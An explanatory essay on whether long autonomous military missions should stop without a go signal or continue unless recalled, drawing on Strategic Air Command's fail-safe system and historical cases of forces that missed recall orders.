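# Go Signals and Recall Signals: What an Autonomous Military Mission Lasting Weeks Should Do When It Hears Nothing

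## What are the two rules, and why do weeks at sea make the choice hard?

Any armed force that sends a weapon on a long journey has to decide in advance what it should do if messages from home stop arriving. There are two basic rules. Under *positive control*, the mission stops, or goes no further, unless it receives a new signal to continue. Under *continue-unless-recalled*, the mission runs to its end unless it receives a signal calling it off. The US Air Force developed the best-known form of positive control in the late 1950s for nuclear bombers, whose crews flew for hours at a time. The choice matters again because the US Navy wants uncrewed vessels that can stay at sea for weeks, with nobody aboard to decide what to do when an order doesn't arrive.

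### One voyage, run under each rule

Suppose a country at war sends out an uncrewed vessel for 21 days. Its orders are to attack one military target, an enemy naval fuel depot, on the evening of day 21. Headquarters has planned a daily *contact window* at noon, when the vessel can receive messages. A *go signal* permits the vessel to continue its mission or to attack, and a *recall signal* ends the mission or forbids the attack. Both carry authentication that lets equipment on board check that the sender was entitled to send them. Headquarters only transmits these decisions. They are made by the *political authority*, the officials legally entitled to start, continue or end the use of force, such as a president or a cabinet. On the morning of day 15, the political authority signs a ceasefire.

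If every message gets through, the ceasefire ends the mission under either rule. Under positive control, headquarters stops sending go signals, and the vessel turns for home when noon passes without one. Under continue-unless-recalled, headquarters sends a recall signal, and the vessel turns for home when the signal arrives.

Now suppose that enemy jamming begins on day 14 and lasts for the rest of the voyage. A run of missed windows from one cause like this is a *blackout*, and a broken receiver would also produce one. Under positive control, the vessel gets no go signal at noon on day 14 and turns back, the day before the ceasefire is signed. Under continue-unless-recalled, it sails on. Headquarters sends the recall signal on day 15 and repeats it every noon, but the vessel never receives it. From the moment of signing, the vessel carries *stale intent*, meaning orders from an authority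 that has since changed its mind, lost office or made peace. On day 21, six days into the ceasefire, it attacks the depot, in what is called a *stale strike*.

Without the ceasefire, positive control leads to the wrong outcome. The talks fail, the leaders still want the depot destroyed, and the same jamming begins on day 14. The vessel under continue-unless-recalled carries out the attack they want, while the vessel under positive control is already on its way home. This is a *wrongful abort*, in which a mission that the authority still wants is abandoned because no signal arrived.

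| What the leaders want from day 15 | Messages | Positive control | Continue-unless-recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Arrive | Turns back | Turns back |
| Peace | Blackout from day 14 | Turns back | Stale strike |
| The attack | Arrive | Attacks | Attacks |
| The attack | Blackout from day 14 | Wrongful abort | Attacks |

The two rules lead to different outcomes only during a blackout, because each interprets silence differently. Under positive control, silence could mean either that headquarters has withheld the go signal or that the signal got lost. Under continue-unless-recalled, it could mean either that headquarters has nothing to say or that its recall signal got lost. The vessel cannot tell which explanation is true, so its designers have to choose one before it sails. Better radio makes the choice matter less often but doesn't remove it. Headquarters could send a daily "no change"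 message so that the vessel's software could distinguish a lack of new orders from a failed channel, but someone would still have to decide what the vessel does on a day when the message doesn't arrive.

A stale strike is still possible under positive control. In the example each go signal is good for one day, which makes it an *expiring authority*, a permission that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. Had the leaders signed the ceasefire at one o'clock on day 21, an hour after the last go signal, the attack that evening would have been stale under positive control too. If each permission lasts *T* days and the mission lasts *D* days, the leaders' intent can be at most *T* days out of date at the time of an attack under positive control, and at most *D* days under continue-unless-recalled. In the example those limits are one day and 21 days. Shortening *T* lowers the limit under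 positive control, but it adds more windows at which a lost message can end a mission that the leaders want. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, set its limit by location instead of time. A bomber could not fly past its *fail-safe point* without a go signal.

### Three meanings of "positive control"

The bomber rule appears in a 1958 paper, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published in the State Department's historical documents. The Air Force chief of staff told the heads of the other armed services that he could launch the alert bombers with "positive assurance" that they would not go on to their targets without a specific instruction. He called the concept "Fail Safe", and Strategic Air Command came to call it positive control.

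Nuclear planners use the same two words in nearly the opposite way. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, Ashton Carter (1985) distinguished negative control ("Do not shoot until told") from positive control ("But respond reliably to authentic orders"). He also described bombers that would fly north, circle and return to base if no order reached them. That procedure is negative control by his definitions, but Strategic Air Command called it positive control. The planners' usage is still current, and the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), a study of a US nuclear command instruction, equates positive control with the assurance that nuclear weapons can always be used.

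Drone operators often mean something plainer by the phrase, that a person is steering the aircraft at this moment and it is responding.

These differences could cause serious misunderstandings in a planning meeting. A nuclear planner might say that the vessel in the blackout, sailing on towards the depot under continue-unless-recalled, is under positive control, since the weapon is reliably carrying out an authentic order. A drone operator would say that nobody has control of it. By Strategic Air Command's standard, it should have turned back on day 14. From here on, "positive control" has only the Strategic Air Command meaning.

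### Always and never

The planners' two kinds of control come from an older problem that resembles the vessel's. Peter Feaver (2017) called it the always/never dilemma in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee. For deterrence to work, adversaries must believe that a country could use its nuclear weapons even after a devastating first strike. Yet one accidental or unauthorised detonation could be catastrophic, so the country also needs high assurance that none will happen. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, sets the standard that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never in any other circumstances.

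Feaver argued that measures for one half tend to weaken the other. If a president hands launch authority to lower commanders in advance, an enemy can no longer disarm the country by destroying its capital, but a confused or disobedient officer has a weapon available. Tight restrictions carry the opposite risk, and Feaver warned of designs that make the system "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe". He thought there was no single best balance and that leaders have to keep adjusting it.

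The wrongful abort is a clear failure of "always". The stale strike fits "never" less neatly, because somebody authorised it. Feaver was talking about accidental and unauthorised use, but the vessel that attacks on day 21 is neither malfunctioning nor disobeying, and its orders were lawful when it sailed. For a land-based missile, whose flight Carter put at 30 minutes, it hardly matters whether "authorised" means authorised at launch or on impact. Over a three-week voyage, an attack that was authorised at the start may no longer be authorised when it happens. The official aims of American nuclear command allow for this in principle, since the Department of Defense lists the authorised "termination" of nuclear operations alongside their "employment".

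The dilemma is less severe for a single conventionally armed vessel than for a nuclear bomber. If the vessel turns back, the country still has its deterrent. If it strikes a fuel depot on an outdated order, it could wreck a ceasefire and kill people after the fighting was supposed to have stopped, but it would do less harm than a nuclear explosion. Because the stakes are smaller on both sides, the right balance for the bomber may be wrong for the vessel.

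### From a day in the air to weeks at sea

Official documents strongly suggest that the Navy is planning for missions lasting weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a Navy budget request for vessels "capable of weeks-long deployments and trans-oceanic transits". The Navy has since replaced that programme but is still pursuing the same goal. It ordered 30 medium uncrewed vessels in September 2026, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is aiming for longer missions. Its *NOMARS At-sea Demo* (2025) gives a design figure of up to one year at sea without human intervention for the USX-1 *Defiant*, a 180-foot ship with no provision for people on board.

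Those are goals. In the tests that led to the September order, each boat had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from its command station, an official told reporters, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. A law reproduced by the Congressional Research Service requires the Navy to see a vessel's propulsion and electrical systems run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without maintenance before it accepts delivery. A 21-day voyage is therefore shorter than the run the law requires of the machinery, but nearly 20 times as long as the run the Navy's recent tests required of the software.

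For comparison, Strategic Air Command's official history of alert operations (1991) describes a 1959 test that kept five B-52s in the air around the clock, with each crew flying a 24-hour sortie. A whole sortie would fit between two of the vessel's noon windows.

Leaders can change their minds within a day, and a false alarm might take only minutes to clear up, but much more can change in three weeks. Governments can negotiate, fall or lose a vote, the enemy can move out of the depot, and the officer who approved the target can hand over to a successor who would not have approved it. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". It is obvious whose intentions those are on a short flight, but it may not be on day 21, and the commander's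 intentions may have changed since the vessel last received word of them.

A longer voyage also requires more contacts. A vessel that needs a go signal every noon for three weeks has 21 occasions on which to abort by mistake, so even a small chance of failure at each adds up. Planners can reduce this risk by letting the vessel miss two or three windows before it turns back. This increases *T*, which makes mistaken aborts less likely but leaves more time for the vessel's orders to go out of date. It also does little against a blackout, which can outlast any allowance short enough to guard against a strike that commanders no longer want.

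A vessel built for weeks at sea does have one advantage over a bomber, which burns fuel quickly and has to go on or go home. The vessel may be able to stop and wait for the jamming to end. Waiting would turn some wrongful aborts into delays, although a delay can be as bad as an abort if the target moves or the chance passes.

The lack of a crew is harder to make up for. Bomber crews had strict instructions, but they could find an order odd, check it again, or connect it with something they had heard on the radio. Feaver told the senators that it had been possible for decades to take people out of the nuclear launch sequence, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought this extremely foolhardy. In his account, people introduce risks but can also catch mistakes. An uncrewed vessel in a blackout has only what its designers put on board. They can program it to look for signs of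 peace, but they have to think of those signs in advance, and an enemy who learns them can fake them.

People remain part of the system even when none are aboard the vessel. Feaver described a "paradox of control" in the nuclear forces, in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates a stronger incentive to find work-arounds that nobody higher up fully understands. A vessel's software will not bypass a rule because it is inconvenient, but the people who load its orders might. A unit that has lost several missions because no signal arrived in the noon window has good reason to extend a one-day permission to five days, then to ten. Once the permission reaches 21 days, the vessel is in practice operating under continue-unless-recalled, even if its orders still give the rule another name.

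## How did Strategic Air Command's fail-safe points work?

Strategic Air Command adopted positive control because its bombers might have to take off before officials had decided whether to attack. In the late 1950s, it expected that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach its airfields, and the officials who could order an attack would probably need more time than a missile strike would allow.

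The Soviet Union announced its first test of an intercontinental missile on 26 August 1957. Time's *Fail Safe*, a magazine article on the American response, reported that the Air Force expected its bases to get about 15 minutes' warning of a missile strike. Strategic Air Command set out to cut its reaction time from two hours to 15 minutes. According to the official history published by Air Force Global Strike Command, Strategic Air Command aimed to keep one-third of its aircraft waiting on the ground at all times, with weapons loaded and crews ready.

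Faster crews were of little use if nobody could give them an order in time. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, complained about this in a letter to the Air Force chief of staff (Strategic Air Command, 1957). He had put 129 bombers on alert on 1 October, and the first of those stationed overseas could leave within half an hour. That would hardly protect them, he wrote, if he had to wait two hours for a decision to attack or even for permission to launch. He could not authorize the use of the weapons himself. He could have sent the bombers towards their targets as an emergency dispersal, but he feared this would leave him worse off than keeping them on the ground, presumably because they would have needed to land and refuel just when he wanted them.

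The warning was also unreliable. General Thomas White, the chief of staff, rated the early warning he had as marginal and expected future radars to pick up false targets. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* quotes an April 1962 newspaper report of a similar fault. When a key electronic system failed at the North American air defence headquarters, Strategic Air Command alerted its stations worldwide, and aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs moved onto the runways. Power said afterwards that he had suspected a signal failure and had not alerted the president. A commander who ordered an attack on such evidence might start a war because of an equipment fault, but one who waited for certainty might lose the bombers.

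White separated the decision to take off from the decision to attack. In the memorandum published by the State Department, numbered CSAFM-72-58, he told the other service chiefs that on 1 March 1958 he had instructed Power to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency, under the "Fail Safe" rule. Power could now launch his bombers to save them, even on weak evidence of an attack, because launching them no longer committed anyone to attacking. According to *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, President Eisenhower approved the system that year. One online copy of the memorandum, the U.S. Air Force's *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force* (1956), is dated 10 March 1956. That must be a copying error, since the memorandum's number ends in 58 and White refers to the instruction of 1 March 1958 in the past tense.

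### From the alarm to the target

The procedure began when radar picked up something that nobody could identify. As Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described it, Power or a deputy then chose one of scores of prepared war plans and ordered some or all of about 70 bases to carry it out. The crews took off and flew toward their targets through a fail-safe point, which differed from mission to mission. They didn't know whether they were flying a drill.

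While the bombers were in the air, headquarters tried to find out whether the warning was real. Time's reporters thought it overwhelmingly likely that a recall signal would reach the bombers well before the fail-safe point. This is plausible for bombers starting from the United States, because a missile warning would prove true or false within the missiles' half-hour flight, while the bombers still had a long way to go.

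Before take-off, officers instructed each crew to turn round and fly home if it reached the point without a go signal, so the crew needed no further message to return. Burr instead described bombers circling at their fail-safe locations until someone ordered them on or back. In White's memorandum, the document closest to the order itself, they return automatically. A crew with a dead radio would not attack in either version, but in Burr's it would circle until its fuel ran low.

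Before flying on after a go signal, the crew checked the order with its base, then checked the message and radio frequency in case an enemy had sent a decoy, and then waited for a second order confirming the first. On later airborne patrols, two crewmen and the pilot each had to authenticate the coded signal, according to Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen*. A crew could arm its weapons only beyond the fail-safe point. The go order had to come from the president, who would pass it to Power, or from a group of senior officials in Washington if the president was unable to act.

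These checks made a mistaken attack less likely, but each one added a way for a genuine order to fail. A crew that received the first message but missed the confirmation would return home even during a real war.

A bomber that had received a confirmed go signal and passed the fail-safe point would attack if it heard nothing more. Time reported that the command could still recall the aircraft until it released its bombs. On a single flight, Strategic Air Command therefore used positive control up to the fail-safe point and continue-unless-recalled from there to the target.

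The phrase "fail safe" came from engineering, where designers assume that a device will eventually fail and arrange for the failure to do as little harm as possible. Time's example was the dead man's throttle, which brings a train to an emergency stop if the driver collapses. The comparison fits a false alarm, when a bomber does no harm by turning back, but not a real attack, when the country would need the bombers to keep going.

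### Would the go signal get through?

White reported that tests over the previous few months had passed the go signal to 95% of the aircraft involved, and he expected the figure to approach 100% soon. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, gives a lower figure for a test called Noah's Ark, which ran from 15 November 1957 to 15 January 1958. The command divided its outbound routes into 12 and chose radio stations along each. Before reaching its fail-safe point, a crew called these stations and tried to collect the go signal, which headquarters had relayed through the Air Force's global network. Of 65 missions, 50 succeeded, or 77%. Wainstein and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to poor briefing of crews and shortcomings at the supporting ground facilities.

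White's figure may be for aircraft and the Noah's Ark figure for missions, each of which could include several aircraft. If missions averaged five aircraft and succeeded only when every aircraft got the message, a 95% rate per aircraft would produce a 77% rate per mission. This explanation is a guess, and White may have included later tests that went better. He was also making a case to the other chiefs for a system he had already ordered into use, so the lower figure deserves at least as much weight as his.

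Power wrote that he expected to have 157 bombers on alert by 7 January 1958. If 5% of them missed the go signal, about eight would wrongly turn back, and if 23% missed it, about 36 would. A large force can absorb eight wrongful aborts, particularly if planners send more than one aircraft against the most important targets, but a vessel operating alone has no backup.

Both figures also came from peacetime. The command would need the go signal most after a Soviet strike, when its transmitters might be destroyed. Wainstein and colleagues noted that the high-frequency radio system the command was using by March 1960 had four ground stations, all fixed and unprotected, and that nuclear explosions could interrupt its signals. Jamming and natural disturbances could affect it too. If the stations went silent after a real attack, positive control would send the surviving bombers home, and an enemy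 could choose its first targets with that in mind.

The command tried to fix this with an airborne headquarters. From July 1960 it kept a converted tanker aircraft on 15-minute alert near Omaha, with a general aboard who could launch the alert force under positive control and pass on the go signal. In 42 flights without notice, the aircraft took off an average of 11.4 minutes after the order. Continuous flights began on 3 February 1961. Wainstein and colleagues judged that this gave the command only a rudimentary ability to alert and direct the force.

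### Why it is easier to launch something that will come back

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), a strategist at the RAND Corporation, gave the clearest argument for the system outside the Air Force. He compared two ways a government might respond to an uncertain warning. It could launch a bomber "with orders to return to base unless instructed to continue to its assigned target", or it could fire a missile with a thermonuclear warhead. He thought firing the missile would be a much harder decision. Leaders would wait for clearer evidence, take longer to decide, and be less likely to act at all. If several allied governments had to agree, as they would over American missiles stationed in Europe, each could read the evidence differently and weigh its own interests.

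Wohlstetter allowed that engineers might find a way to recall or divert a missile in flight, but he objected that any such device could fail electronically or mechanically, and the missile would then continue to its target. A missile with a recall device would follow a continue-unless-recalled rule, with no crew to notice a fault. The bomber already had its instruction to return on board at take-off, so that instruction did not depend on any equipment working later.

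The National Security Council's planning staff reached a similar view in July 1960. In a study that Burr published, they doubted that American policy would permit launching missiles based only on a warning system, because nobody could recall them. They considered the ability to recall bombers an important advantage.

Wohlstetter listed making the decision to retaliate and communicating it among the hurdles that any retaliatory force must clear. He wrote that bombers on patrol had "severe problems" with communication because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres. Positive control made it easier to order the bombers to take off, but an attack still depended heavily on a second order reaching them.

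If a launch is easier to order, commanders will probably order it more often, and every launch sends armed bombers towards a country that may not know they are due to turn back. White did not dwell on this danger. He assured the other chiefs that launching on a false alarm under the new rule would not carry "the slightest risk". That was roughly true of the risk that his own crews would attack by mistake, but it did not cover what the Soviet Union might do when it saw them coming.

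### The Soviet complaint

On 18 April 1958 the Soviet representative at the United Nations, Arkady Sobolev, complained that American aircraft were flying towards the Soviet frontier with atomic and hydrogen bombs, and asked for an urgent discussion (UN Security Council, 1958). Time reported that Moscow had based its campaign on an article by the president of the United Press news agency, which described an imaginary flight. It also reported that no bomber launched because of an unidentified radar signal had ever reached its fail-safe point.

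The argument ended on 2 May with two votes. The UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records that the United States proposed an international inspection zone in the Arctic to protect against surprise attack. Ten members voted for the proposal, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet Union proposed that the council call on the United States to stop sending nuclear-armed aircraft towards other countries' frontiers. Nine members voted against, Sweden abstained, and only the Soviet Union voted in favour.

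Henry Cabot Lodge, for the United States, said that the inspection zone addressed the fear the Soviet Union claimed to have. He called the complaint an obvious attempt to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks". Sobolev replied that only an end to the flights, not inspection, would remove the danger of a sudden atomic war.

The votes are weak evidence of who was right, since the nine included the United States and several of its allies. Both governments had a point. Grounding the bombers would have restored the weakness that positive control was meant to correct. But positive control reassured the Soviet government far less than the American one, because the Soviets had no way of checking the rule. It consisted of instructions to crews and coded messages, and the position of the fail-safe point changed with each mission. Until the bombers turned back, a Soviet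 radar operator would have seen the same approach whether or not the crews meant to turn.

### Keeping bombers in the air

Besides launching on warning, the command could save bombers by keeping a few in the air all the time. American bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about 4% of the time, including flights without bombs, but Wohlstetter noted that many people believed one-third of the force was already airborne and ready for combat. Keeping a third of the bombers on continuous patrol would have been extremely expensive.

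In July 1958 officers asked Eisenhower to approve a much smaller operation. The *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958) proposed sending one B-52 with two weapons from Loring air base in Maine every six hours on a 20-hour flight. Each aircraft would have enough fuel to reach Soviet targets for about 18 of those hours, so three would always be ready to attack. The officers also planned to launch each unit's ground alert force without notice about once a year, under positive control, with the bombers returning at or before a set point.

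The test, called Head Start, ran from 15 September to 15 December 1958. Burr (2010), introducing an Air Force film about the test, described a route over Canada and Greenland with refuelling on the way. Headquarters sent the crews frequent "Foxtrot" messages that needed no answer. A Foxtrot message marked "no test" would have committed them to combat.

These routine messages worked like a daily "no change" message to the vessel, since a crew that stopped hearing them would know that something had failed. Crews did not reply, so headquarters could not tell from the messages alone which aircraft had heard them. The format was also dangerous because a routine call and an order to attack were the same kind of message, which made the authentication procedure more important.

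Air Force leaders sent the command's first report on Head Start back to be redone, and even the final version left open how much continuous flying would wear out the B-52s. Airborne alert became routine only a few years later, under the name Chrome Dome. It ended in 1968 after two crashes, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Both spread radioactive debris, and the Air Force nearly lost a bomb off the Spanish coast. In Spain a B-52 collided with its tanker, and in Greenland a fire on board forced the crew to bail out, so neither crash was a failure of positive control. The patrols ended because flying hydrogen bombs every day was dangerous, even with crews who would never have attacked without an order.

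### The novelists' version

Most people who have heard of fail-safe points know them from fiction. In *Red Alert*, which Peter George published in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant, an American general deliberately sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The novel became the basis for the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a technical fault transmits the attack order.

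In both *Fail-Safe* and *Red Alert*, the bombers head for their targets because the crews receive an order that looks genuine, not because they hear nothing. The trouble comes after they pass the fail-safe point, when silence means carry on, as it did in the real system. The crews in *Fail-Safe* have orders to ignore spoken recalls because an enemy could imitate them. In *Red Alert* the recall eventually works for most of the bombers, but one has a damaged radio and keeps flying. The real procedure guarded against the accident in *Fail-Safe* by requiring a second order to confirm the first, though this would offer less protection if one fault could produce both messages.

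Two years before *Fail-Safe* appeared, the economist Thomas Schelling praised *Red Alert* in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960). He said its value did not depend on whether Strategic Air Command was really organised as the book described. He admired the ingenuity of the scheme and the last-minute bargaining between the two governments, and thought the book more thoughtful about how a war might start than any non-fiction then available.

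Schelling himself argued that "accidents do not cause war". People decide to go to war, and an accident matters when it leads them to decide quickly. They hurry because they believe that whoever strikes first has an enormous advantage. Leaders who expect to lose their forces within minutes cannot risk waiting to see whether an alarm is false, and they know that the other side is under the same pressure. As a remedy, he proposed a force that could survive an attack, so that neither side had to hurry.

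This led Schelling to defend airborne alert against the charge that it was accident-prone. Even if it was, he wrote, having some bombers safe in the air would put American leaders under less pressure to act on an ambiguous warning, and the Soviet government could be calmer because it knew this. A system could therefore have more accidents and still make accidental war less likely. The crashes in Spain and Greenland are consistent with this, since they were serious accidents that brought neither the United States nor the Soviet Union close to war. Two cases can't prove the wider claim, and Schelling's reasoning applies less well to bombers launched in a crisis, which might look to Moscow like the start of an attack.

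The philosopher Sidney Hook answered the second novel in a short book, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963). He objected to the claim in the novel's preface that the laws of probability made such an accident certain sooner or later. The claim holds if the yearly chance never falls below some fixed level above zero. At a constant 1% a year, an accident becomes more likely than not after 69 years. But if people halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance would stay below 2% forever. Halving it every year would be very hard, and nobody knew the starting figure. The novelists were right that the risk accumulates, but they had not shown that an accident was certain.

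The Air Force responded with a film, *SAC Command Post*, made in 1963 and 1964. According to Burr, it was meant to show that bombers would turn back unless they received a go message, and that crews could use their weapons only by acting together on authenticated orders. The Air Force never released the film, and Burr found no clear explanation why. He noted that it left out how far a crew could act on its own. Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot whom Burr cites, recalled that no electronic lock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. In hindsight, he was amazed at how completely the system had relied on the crews' integrity.

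### What the bombers relied on

By Clawson's account, positive control was a procedure for trained people to follow when they heard nothing, not a physical barrier to attack. The command worked hard to make sure they did so. The 1958 briefing promised Eisenhower at least 20 hours of realistic ground training on the weapons in every four-month period, and immediate probation for any crew that fell below standard.

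It also helped that the flights lasted hours rather than weeks and were limited by fuel. On the proposed Loring route, an aircraft in the last two hours of its patrol could no longer reach a Soviet target, so it lost the ability to attack even if nobody cancelled anything.

The command also had many chances to get a message through. Crews could try several ground stations on the way out, and those on airborne alert heard from headquarters often enough to know when something had gone wrong. A crew that missed a recall signal before the fail-safe point would turn back anyway. After that point only a recall could stop the attack, and by then the bomber was nearing Soviet defences and perhaps flying through the effects of nuclear explosions. No president ever sent a real go signal, so the command never had to find out how well a recall would work under those conditions.

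## What has happened when forces already on their way had to be called back?

Strategic Air Command never had to stop a bomber that had received a real go signal, but other commanders have had to stop forces already on their way into an attack or into danger. Six cases between 1939 and 2025 left enough of a record to compare. In three, the order to stop missed a unit or reached it too late. In two, a leader reversed a decision at the last moment and the order to stop arrived in time. In the sixth case, that of the Japanese fleet bound for Pearl Harbor, nobody sent a recall signal, although the fleet's orders allowed for one.

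### The Jablunkov Pass, August 1939

Hitler ordered his army to invade Poland at dawn on 26 August 1939. Small teams from the Abwehr, German military intelligence, were to cross the border during the night and seize key points before the troops arrived. Lieutenant Hans-Albrecht Herzner's team was to capture a railway station and tunnel at the Jablunkov Pass, on the border between Poland and Slovakia, before Polish soldiers could blow up the tunnel. The team heard nothing and went ahead, so in practice it followed a continue-unless-recalled rule.

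On 25 August Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland, and Mussolini told Hitler that Italy would stay neutral. That evening, according to EBSCO's *Germany Invades Poland*, Hitler postponed an invasion that was only 12 hours away. In Nuremberg trial testimony reproduced in TracesOfWar's *Hearing Wilhelm Keitel 2*, Wilhelm Keitel, who ran the armed forces high command, recalled Hitler telling him, "Stop everything at once, get Brauchitsch immediately. I need time for negotiations." Keitel telephoned the order to Walther von Brauchitsch, the army's commander-in-chief.

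The armies on the border stopped, but Herzner did not. *The commemoration of the defenders of the tunnel and railway station* (2022), published by IPN, Poland's official institute for the history of the period, confirms that the order did not reach his team. Accounts differ on why. Peter Zablocki, writing for the Warfare History Network, thought that headquarters overlooked one group in the rush. Adolf Pilch, who came from a town near the pass, said in an oral history quoted in Atlas Obscura's *For Sale* that the Germans would not send the order by radio because it would have revealed that they were starting a war. An article on the website Weapons and Warfare says that headquarters halted 15 of the 16 teams in time, but Herzner's was already on the move. It also says that radio operators tried desperately to reach him, which doesn't fit Pilch's explanation. The article cites no sources and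 contradicts itself elsewhere, so the reason remains uncertain.

Herzner reported by telegram that his company had crossed the frontier at about 01:00 without incident. His men took the station but not the tunnel. A telephonist in the station's basement called the Polish guards, and the Germans withdrew around midday with two men wounded. A German general apologised to his Polish counterpart and blamed the attack on an insane individual.

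This was a stale strike in the strict sense, since Herzner was carrying out an order Hitler had already suspended. Estimates of his force range from 24 men to about 70, but even so small an attack warned Poland that an invasion was probably close. The Polish government therefore quietly sped up its mobilisation, and the air force moved most of its working aircraft to secondary airfields. When the real invasion came on 1 September, German bombers spent the first days attacking mostly empty airfields.

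### The fleet bound for Pearl Harbor, 1941

Six Japanese aircraft carriers under Vice-Admiral Chuichi Nagumo left the Kuril Islands on 26 November 1941, Japanese time, while Japanese diplomats were still negotiating in Washington. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, had not yet handed over his government's final proposals. Nagumo's orders required him to turn back if the talks succeeded, and he could not attack until a later message set the date.

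On 2 December, the day after an imperial conference approved war, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Combined Fleet, sent the message "Climb Mount Niitaka 1208". It told the fleet to attack on 8 December, which was 7 December in Hawaii. Nagumo's ships received it by listening to broadcasts from Japan, but they could not acknowledge it because they were keeping radio silence to hide their position. Strategic Air Command's crews later collected their routine messages by listening without transmitting, too.

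The attack came 12 days after the fleet sailed and six days after the go signal, and it killed about 2,400 Americans. During those six days Nagumo was in the same position as a bomber crew beyond its fail-safe point, except that the crew would have been there for only a few hours. If the diplomats had reached an agreement on 5 December, peace would have depended on a recall signal reaching ships that could not confirm they had heard it.

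Yamamoto seems to have worried about obedience as well as radio communication. By later accounts, he told his officers before they sailed that a recall would apply even if the aircraft had already left the carriers. Some objected, and he replied that anyone who could not obey should resign. He never sent the recall, so nobody found out whether they would have obeyed.

### Convoy U2A, June 1944

The Allies planned to land in Normandy on 5 June 1944. The slower vessels had to set out well before the others, and many were already at sea when General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, decided early on 4 June to wait a day for better weather. The convoys' orders were in effect continue-unless-recalled, because their timetable would take them to the beaches unless someone changed it.

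Naval headquarters signalled that D-Day was postponed, and most of the convoys at sea turned back. Convoy U2A, with well over a hundred vessels carrying American troops and equipment to Utah Beach, missed the signal. It sailed on and was south of the Isle of Wight by morning.

Commanders ashore realised that the convoy was still heading for France and sent aircraft to find it. In the best-known account, the pilot of a small seaplane dropped a written message in a canister, missed, then succeeded with a second. The convoy turned round, but its crews had a rough passage back to the English coast and little time to rest before they set out again for the landing on 6 June.

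U2A might otherwise have arrived off a defended coast a day early and alone. The Germans could have destroyed much of it and would have had a strong hint about where the main force was going. Herzner's team, with far fewer men, gave Poland the same kind of warning.

### USS Liberty, June 1967

The USS *Liberty* was an American intelligence ship that was listening to radio traffic off Egypt's Sinai peninsula when Israel and its neighbours went to war on 5 June 1967. It had no orders to attack anyone and carried only four machine guns. Its case belongs with the others because the ship was following an old instruction about where to sail and would keep following it until a new one arrived.

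On the first day of the war, the commander of the US Sixth Fleet ordered all his ships and aircraft to stay at least 100 miles from the coasts of the warring countries. The *Liberty* was not then part of his fleet, according to a congressional report released by the U.S. Department of Defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent their own order at 01:10 GMT on 8 June for the ship to stay at least 100 nautical miles from Israel, Syria and Egypt. Israeli forces attacked her at 12:05 GMT, nearly 11 hours later.

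The ship did not receive the order in time. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-007-1*, an official US Navy history, counts five messages from Washington that staff misrouted or dropped. The news agency JTA, reporting on published testimony, traced the first mistake to an Army communications centre in the Pentagon. According to the Navy's history, just before the attack the ship received a message telling her to act on an earlier order from the Joint Chiefs, which she had never received. A history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes an inquiry by a General Russ, who found no evidence that any of the messages he traced had reached the ship. Both accounts can be true if he traced only the messages that contained the new distance.

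Russ also found that the Joint Chiefs had bypassed the European commander by giving spoken instructions to the Navy's headquarters in Europe. That headquarters and the Sixth Fleet then took time to turn the instructions into orders.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Chronology Events* calls it extremely unlikely that the *Liberty* could have received the Joint Chiefs' order and acted on it in time, partly because the European commander still had to issue an implementing message. The distance supports this. American officials put her 13.6 nautical miles off Sinai when Israel attacked. She would have needed five hours to get 100 miles out from about that position at 17 knots, roughly the top speed of a ship of her type. The order therefore had to pass through every headquarters, reach the ship and take effect within about six hours.

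The attack killed 34 Americans and wounded 171. Israel expressed regret and offered to make amends. This is the only one of the six cases in which the people who missed the message were the ones who died as a result.

### The strike on Iran that did not happen, June 2019

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump prepared to retaliate on the night of 20 June. Accounts conflict about which rule the forces were following.

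Trump tweeted the next morning that he had been ready to hit three sites when he asked how many people would die, and a general told him 150. He said he stopped the strike 10 minutes beforehand because that toll was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Baldor and Riechmann (2019), reporting for the Associated Press, described this as the cancellation of missile strikes. WABE's *Trump Says Strike On Iran Was ‘Cocked And Loaded’* reported that he had approved the attack and called it off after the first moves, citing a *New York Times* report that planes were already in the air and ships in position. On this account, Trump recalled forces that were already carrying out the attack.

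Trump gave a different version in an NBC interview the same day. DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) reported him saying that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air yet. The War Zone's *Here's Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* quoted more of the interview, in which he added that the planes would soon have taken off and reached a point where "you could not turn back". On this account, the forces were waiting for a go signal, as they would under positive control, and he decided not to send it.

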